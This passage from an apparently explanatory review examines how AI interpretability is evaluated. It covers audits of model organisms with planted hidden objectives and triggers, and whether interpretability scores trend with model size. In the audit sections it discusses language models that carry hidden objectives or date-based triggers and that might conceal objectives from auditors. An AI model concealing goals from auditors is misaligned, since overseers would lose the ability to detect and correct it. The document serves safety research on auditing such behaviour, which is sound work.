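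Understanding the whole network may be necessary to confidently rule out a hidden objective, but it isn't sufficient, because researchers would still have to search through everything they had reverse-engineered. They could miss the objective, just as programmers with access to all of a program's source code still overlook bugs. Researchers would therefore have to measure how often such searches miss hidden objectives, as they would for any other test.

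Reliably ruling out a hidden objective that could appear under any circumstances may require nearly as much understanding of a model as explaining the whole network, even though the question is specific. The pragmatic programme is strongest where a positive answer is useful, such as when investigating something that has already gone wrong. The case for the ambitious programme is stronger when a developer wants to certify that a model is safe, but it does not yet have a method that works at the necessary scale.

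### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Both error rates come from models with known flaws, which researchers usually planted themselves. Such models are called model organisms. Sheshadri and colleagues note that theirs may be easier to audit than models whose problems arise on their own, because brief training on a single behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of the network's activity. Nanda and colleagues are wary of generalising from constructed models for a similar reason, although they consider auditing games good tests of understanding.

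Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that planting a flaw can also make a model harder to study. They compared two of the cake-baking models from Szablewski and colleagues' experiment, both of which showed the planted behaviour 71 percent of the time. One responded normally in ordinary conversation, while the other repeated itself. The logit lens, a technique that translates activity in the middle of a network into words, produced words related to the planted behaviour more often for the model that responded normally.

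Across 19 models from that experiment, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their original abilities. Its success correlated with their scores on a general knowledge test (0.76) and with their conversation quality (0.61). The sample is small and includes only three planted behaviours, but Wang and colleagues found a related pattern in a second set of models, which followed hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. When they retrained 80 of these models with a less damaging method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities improved most.

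Planting can also make a flaw unrealistically obvious. Some of the cake-baking models had learned their false beliefs from artificial documents. Wang and colleagues ran these models and the original on unrelated web pages, subtracted the original's activity from that of the altered models, and translated the difference into words. Some of the words were about the planted subject, so an auditor with both versions of the model would hardly need to investigate. Success rates on planted flaws may therefore be too high or too low, depending on the tool and how the researchers planted the flaw.

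Wang and colleagues suggest checking a model organism for more than the planted behaviour. It should keep its general abilities, and its reasoning and internal activity on ordinary prompts should be hard to tell apart from the original model's. One way to get closer to this is to mix the weights of the two models:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ are the original weights, W₁ are the weights after planting the behaviour, and q is between 0 and 1. A lower q makes the model more natural but weakens the behaviour. They also planted flaws that a medical model could plausibly pick up from its training data, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Again, an AI auditor's success in finding the flaw was related to how natural the model was in other respects.

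Flaws that arise naturally avoid the problem of realism, and researchers now have real cases to study. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. But no one has a complete list of a model's natural flaws, so investigators can explain the misbehaviour they know about, though they can't count the flaws everyone has missed.

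Developers could get some of this evidence by keeping old versions of their models. When users or researchers discover a new flaw, auditors who have not heard of it could examine an old version that already had it. Their success rate would estimate how often auditors find flaws that nobody planted. The estimate would probably still be too optimistic, because it would include only flaws that someone eventually found.

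## Which evaluations support trend lines across model sizes

People who say that networks become harder or easier to understand as they grow are describing a trend line of interpretability against network size. They can do this without accepting the single-quantity view if they fix a context c, plot I(M; c) for a series of networks, and claim only that the trend holds in that context. Even then, the slope is good evidence about the networks only if the study meets several conditions, and each of the studies below fails to meet at least one.

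### What a trend line needs

- **One instrument.** Researchers have to score every network with the same test, in the same way.
- **A fixed context.** The audience, purpose, question, explanation method and budget of time have to stay the same.
- **Room above and below the scores.** If people answer nearly every question correctly, or do no better than guessing, the line will be flat whatever happens to the networks.
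- **Error bars smaller than the change.** If each score has a standard error of 2 points, only a change of more than about 5.5 points is distinguishable from chance.
- **Validity at every size.** The score has to measure the same thing in large networks as in small ones. Heap and colleagues found that the gap between the SAE scores of trained and random networks was smaller for larger models, so a good score meant less for those models.

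The exact task, the analyst's effort and any AI system that writes or judges the explanations must also stay constant. AI explainers are a particular problem because they improve quickly. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), most automated scoring follows one of two systems, and both start with a language model describing each feature. OpenAI's 2023 system used GPT-4. Delphi, a later system from the research group EleutherAI, cut the cost about 150-fold by using a different test and open-source models. A trend line that combined old scores from one system with new scores from the other would reflect differences in scoring as well as differences between the networks.

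Suppose a small network scores 60 with an old explainer and a large network scores 70 with a new one. If the large network scores only 55 with the old explainer, the change breaks down as follows:

70 − 60 = (55 − 60) + (70 − 55) = −5 + 15

The large network was harder to explain, but it got a better score because its explainer was better. Researchers can find this out only by scoring at least one of the networks with both explainers.

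Ideally the networks also share a design and a training recipe. Otherwise the trend line may show the effect of something else that changed with size.

### Nine vision models in 2023

The best-known human experiment on this question is now mainly of historical interest. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. It was reasonable to expect the larger networks to be easier to interpret, because having more units reduces the need for features to share them, and because earlier work had found that models trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

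Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of these passed their quality checks.

When the examples were ordinary photographs, people scored about 80 percent for all nine models, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. People scored slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, the oldest. Training on 400 million images instead of about a million didn't raise scores either.

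A score of 80 percent could still rise or fall, but the test was as easy as the researchers could make it, since the two test images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. When they took the test images from the 99th percentile of activation instead, accuracy fell sharply. With artificial example images, it fell almost to chance. The units that people had found easiest did not reliably stay the easiest.

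Zimmermann and colleagues tried the harder versions on only two models, which had similar designs but different training data. The flat trend line therefore applies only to how well people can recognise what activates a unit most. How well people can recognise a unit's more ordinary behaviour could still rise or fall with model size.

The nine models also covered only a 13-fold range of sizes and differed in design. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment assumed features correspond to single units. A larger model with clear features spread over many units could therefore score badly.

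### What later experiments changed

Participants could also do fairly well on this test without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000). These images reveal very little about the unit, so participants should have been right about half the time. They were right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, because the weakly activating images let them rule out one answer.

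Subtracting each model's baseline can change a trend line across model sizes. ResNet-50 originally scored 83 percent, and ViT-B/32, which has more than three times as many parameters, scored 80 percent. But ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the correction reverses the ranking.

A third calculation makes the two models nearly equal. ResNet-50 gained 23 of the 40 points available above its baseline (57.5 percent), and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of 46.4 (56.9 percent). The same responses could so support a falling, rising or flat line, depending on how researchers correct for guessing.

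In 2024, Zimmermann and two colleagues automated the test by replacing human judgments with a measure of how similar images look. According to Colin and colleagues, the automated scores correlate with human ones, and the differences between models come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret. The 2023 experiment could easily have missed such units because it sampled only about 84 per model. If 1 percent of a model's units were this hard to interpret, a random sample of 84 would have a 43 percent chance of including none of them.

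Colin and colleagues then ran a new experiment, using SAE features instead of single units and two tasks without multiple-choice answers. They analysed data from 377 participants, who saw what activates a feature and then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. On the clicking task, a spot with average activity scores 50 and the most active spot scores 100.

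The experiment included six models, but only ViT-S and ViT-B, both trained on labelled images, provide a comparison of sizes. ViT-B has about four times as many parameters and scored 86 for clicks, compared with 80.3 for ViT-S. Different people's descriptions also agreed slightly more for ViT-B, but they fitted the images no better. The other four models were about as large as ViT-B but trained in other ways, and they scored between 71 and 79.7. The training method therefore made a difference of up to 15 points among models of similar size, while the two sizes differed by about 6 points. The number of SAE features also changed with size, from 3,840 for ViT-S to 7,680 for the other models.

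The results also provide some evidence for the single-quantity view. The models' click scores correlated at more than 0.8 with both measures of their descriptions, although pointing and describing are quite different tasks. But both tasks used the same kind of explanation and participants from the same online service, so they covered a narrow range of contexts. People's confidence would have been a poor substitute for either score, since they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest click score.

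Some people plot interpretability against a model's performance instead of its size. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on any of three vision tasks. But they tested only six models, so a rank correlation had to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant, and they could have missed a fairly strong relationship. For example, one measure of people's descriptions had a correlation of −0.77 with performance at image segmentation, which was not significant.

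### Guide Labs' four metrics

Functionally grounded scores are much cheaper, so researchers can apply them to a wider range of sizes. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report the most extensive example here. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretability into language models during training. Before one of its models predicts a token, a concept module rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of three parts:

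h = k + u + ε

Here k comes from known concepts, which belong to a library of more than 33,000 labelled ones. The model learns the unknown concepts behind u for itself, and ε is whatever remains. Madsen and colleagues used four metrics:

- **Concept loss** measures how badly the module predicts which labelled concepts are present in a passage. Lower is better.
- **Concept independence loss** measures how much the known and unknown parts overlap statistically. Lower is better.
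- **Concept contribution** is the share of a prediction that comes through k and u instead of ε. Higher is better.
- **Known concept alignment** is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept promotes most match its label. Higher is better.

For example, if k, u and ε contribute 3, 5 and 2 to a token's score, the concept contribution is (3 + 5)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.8.

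All four metrics improved over three orders of magnitude of training compute, both for models that write one token at a time and for diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. Compute alone explained 49 to 75 percent of the variance in each metric. Madsen and colleagues conclude that, by these metrics, their models become easier to understand as they grow.

The metrics require the built-in module, so they can't show whether an ordinary language model becomes easier or harder to understand as it grows. The module also makes up about 89 percent of a model with 10 million parameters but only about 4 percent of one with 8 billion, so the models on the trend line differ in make-up as well as size.

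A score can improve without people understanding the model any better. Concept contribution counts unknown concepts as well as known ones, so it could rise to 1 even if most of each prediction came through concepts that nobody had labelled. Developers could also fix it at 1 by removing ε. Madsen and colleagues considered this but kept ε because removing it made the model less capable.

The two losses improved mainly with more parameters, while alignment improved mainly with more training text. A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to choose between a larger model that scores better on the losses and a smaller model, trained for longer, that scores better on alignment. Even within this family, "interpretability improves with scale" can mean different things depending on whether scale refers to parameters or data.

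### Forecasting a larger model

A trend line is more convincing if it predicts the score of a larger model that researchers didn't use to draw it. Madsen and colleagues used their smaller diffusion models to forecast the scores of Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They made one set of forecasts from compute alone and another from parameters and training tokens separately:

| Metric | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
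|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Three of the forecasts were fairly close. For independence loss, the model did better than one forecast and much worse than the other, even though the method that produced the second forecast had explained more of the variance among the small models.

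Independence loss also rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, to about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to changes in the training schedule whose effect they could not see in their small experiments. They then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, partly to fix the problem. The final score therefore reflects a changed training procedure as well as a larger model.

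The researchers also had trouble using the concepts to control a late version of the model from the main run. Strengthening a concept made the text express it more than a prompt did, but also made the text much less fluent. Some of the less common concepts never became active, even with very strong interventions. The researchers found that this was because training had not included such interventions, and they later trained the model for them. Most of the metrics had looked good during the run, so a good trend did not guarantee that people could use the concepts.

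Being able to predict a metric doesn't show that it is valid. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared online in 2024, reports that larger SAEs trained on one network, Claude 3 Sonnet, reached lower losses, as scaling laws had predicted. But the paper calls the loss "only a proxy" for interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour, and also examines the features themselves.

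### Heatmaps in larger vision models

Another functionally grounded study found no consistent improvement in explanation quality with model size. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 vision models with 6.9 to 302.8 million parameters. They used five methods to produce heatmaps of the pixels that most affected each model's output, then compared the heatmaps with masks marking the relevant region, such as the infected part of a lung or the animal in a photograph.

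One of their two scores is the share of the highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, counting only as many pixels as the mask contains. If the mask covers 1,000 pixels and 300 of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels fall inside it, the score is 0.3. The other score also depends on whether evidence against the model's answer lies outside the mask.

Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 tests of scale, each comparing models from the same family on one dataset, with one explanation method and one score. The largest model did best in 11 tests, smaller models matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no detectable difference. Most of the effects were negligible or small.

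This is good evidence against assuming that larger models have better heatmaps, but weaker evidence that size makes no difference, partly because many of the scores had little room to change. A heatmap that ranked pixels at random would get a score roughly equal to the share of the image that the mask covers. That share averaged 1.4 percent for X-rays of collapsed lungs, and the models' average scores were between 0.9 and 3.3 percent. On the photographs of pets, the masks covered about 30 percent of the image and most of the scores were between 30 and 40 percent. Cedro and Chlebus note that their other score also stayed close to its baseline of 0.5 for three of the methods.

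The range of sizes was narrow too. The largest model in each family had less than four times as many parameters as the smallest.

The masks also mark the parts of an image that people think a model should use. If a larger model learned to use a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a heatmap that correctly showed this would get a low score. A falling line could therefore mean that the explanations had become worse, or that they were still accurate but the models had started relying on the wrong parts of the image.

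### Separating self-description from general ability

Larger language models do better on almost any task that involves writing, so a trend in how well they explain themselves is hard to interpret. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie et al., 2026) includes a baseline to deal with this.

The researchers recorded a model's internal activity after a prompt asking about a topic and subtracted the average activity over all topics. A trained adapter converted the result into a form the model could use, without changing the model itself. The researchers then replaced a word in a new prompt with the converted activity, and the prompt asked the model what it meant. They ranked about 50,000 topics by similarity to the model's answer and checked whether the right one was in the top 100.

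For the baseline, each model described the same topics without naming them, as in the game Taboo, and the researchers scored these descriptions with the same search. This shows how well a model can describe a topic when it doesn't have to read the topic from its own activity.

The experiment covered four Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The Taboo descriptions stopped improving at an intermediate size, but the self-descriptions kept improving and closed part of the gap. The whole trend is therefore probably not explained by larger models being better at describing topics in general. But the Taboo descriptions may have reached the highest score this search could give, in which case the gap would have narrowed even if the larger models were still getting better at describing topics.

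The trend also depended on the method. Without the trained adapter, the score was below 2 percent at every size, too low to reveal a trend. With the adapter, the score rose steadily with model size when the researchers averaged over the middle half of each model's layers. When they used only each model's best layer and required the search to rank the right topic first, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 32.3 percent, below the 14-billion-parameter model's 39.9 percent. Pepper and colleagues point out that both models represent each token with 5,120 numbers between layers. The adapter therefore had the same capacity for both models.

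In this experiment, each model explains its own activity, so the explainer changes along with the network. The result is useful to someone who plans to ask models about themselves, but it does not show that an outside analyst would find the larger models' activity easier to read.

### Trends in audits

The self-description experiment asks one clear question at several sizes: which topic does this activity represent? Application-grounded evaluation can do the same with questions that matter for safety, such as whether a model has a hidden trigger. A trend in the answers holds only for the question asked, because growth can make some things easier to find and others harder. A larger model might represent dates more clearly, which would help an auditor find a trigger that depends on the year. It might also be better at concealing an objective from the auditor. The success rates might then look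 like this invented example:

| Parameters | Finding a date trigger | Finding a concealed objective | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 10 billion | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 100 billion | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The average is flat even though one success rate has doubled and the other has halved, so it should not reassure a developer who is worried about concealed objectives.

Researchers cannot get a trend across model sizes by combining existing audits of different models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in a model with 70 billion parameters, and Szablewski and colleagues did so in models with about a billion. Both studies tried the question-answering technique, but on different behaviours and in different roles, so the difference between their success rates would not isolate the effect of size.

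A direct test could use four model sizes from one family. Researchers would plant the same behaviours in each and check that the models showed them about equally often. Every audit would use the same AI investigator, tools and budget. Auditing each of 14 behaviours 16 times, as AuditBench did in one condition with one way of planting them, would give 224 audits per size. If the audits were independent, a success rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The margin would be larger for conclusions about behaviours in general, because 14 is a small sample.

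Planting a behaviour could itself create a false trend across model sizes. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that one technique worked less well on models that lost more general ability when researchers planted a behaviour. If planting damages small models more than large ones, audits might succeed more often on the large models for that reason alone. Researchers should measure this damage at every size and track false alarms on models without a planted behaviour.

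Using the same investigator throughout isolates the effect of the networks, but developers may care more about whether auditors are keeping up with new models. They could test this by using the best investigator available at the time for each generation of models. Success rates might then rise even if they fell for a fixed investigator, as in the example with the old and new explainers. Both trend lines are useful as long as researchers don't mistake gains from a better investigator for gains in the network's interpretability.

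### Average and total coverage

Most of these scores are averages over a sample of units, features or outputs. An average can stay the same while the amount that nobody understands grows enormously:

| Units in the network | Share explained | Units left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80% | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 200,000 |

The average share explained is the same in both networks, but the larger one has a hundred times as many unexplained units. Analysts would have to explain 99.8 percent of the larger network to leave only 2,000 units unexplained, as in the smaller one. Similarly, in the Gemma 3 models that inneratom-ai measured, the share of neurons needed fell as model size increased, but the number of neurons needed rose.

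At ten minutes per unit, one person would need about two months of full-time work to study the 2,000 units and about 16 years to study the 200,000. The number of pairs that might interact grows even faster, from about 2 million to about 20 billion.

An analyst's effort can be held constant across model sizes by fixing either the total time or the time per unit. If the larger network has a hundred times as many units, giving the analyst one week for each network leaves a hundredth as much time per unit in the larger one, while fixing the time per unit makes the total time a hundred times longer. The score might fall with size under the first rule and stay flat under the second. A regulator with a fixed number of staff would care more about the first result, and a company that can run more AI analysts as its models grow might care more about the second.

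The average interpretability per unit is enough to estimate whether a randomly chosen unit will make sense, but ruling out a hidden objective requires considering all the unexplained units. The number of unexplained units may exaggerate the problem if each unit in the larger network has less effect on the output, so researchers should also report how much of the total effect the explained units account for.

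Testing a sample of units is enough to estimate how many remain unexplained, but not to find out what the unexplained ones do. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing a network with a million units would cost about $3.6 million.

### What each kind of trend can show

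| Kind of evaluation | What a trend may show | What it may not show | What would validate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Whether particular users or investigators become better or worse at a named task as networks grow, with the same tools and budget | Whether other questions become easier or harder to answer | Known flaws and flawless controls at every size, followed by tests on flaws that nobody planted |
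| Human-grounded | Whether people like the participants become better or worse at a simplified task, such as predicting what activates a unit | Whether experts can use this knowledge on a real task, or how much of the network remains unexplained | A separate guessing baseline for each network, easy and hard versions at every size, and a comparison with results on the real task |
| Functionally grounded | Whether a computed score rises or falls among networks to which the same formula applies | Whether people understand the larger networks better or worse | Tests with people on both small and large networks, and a baseline from random networks of each size |
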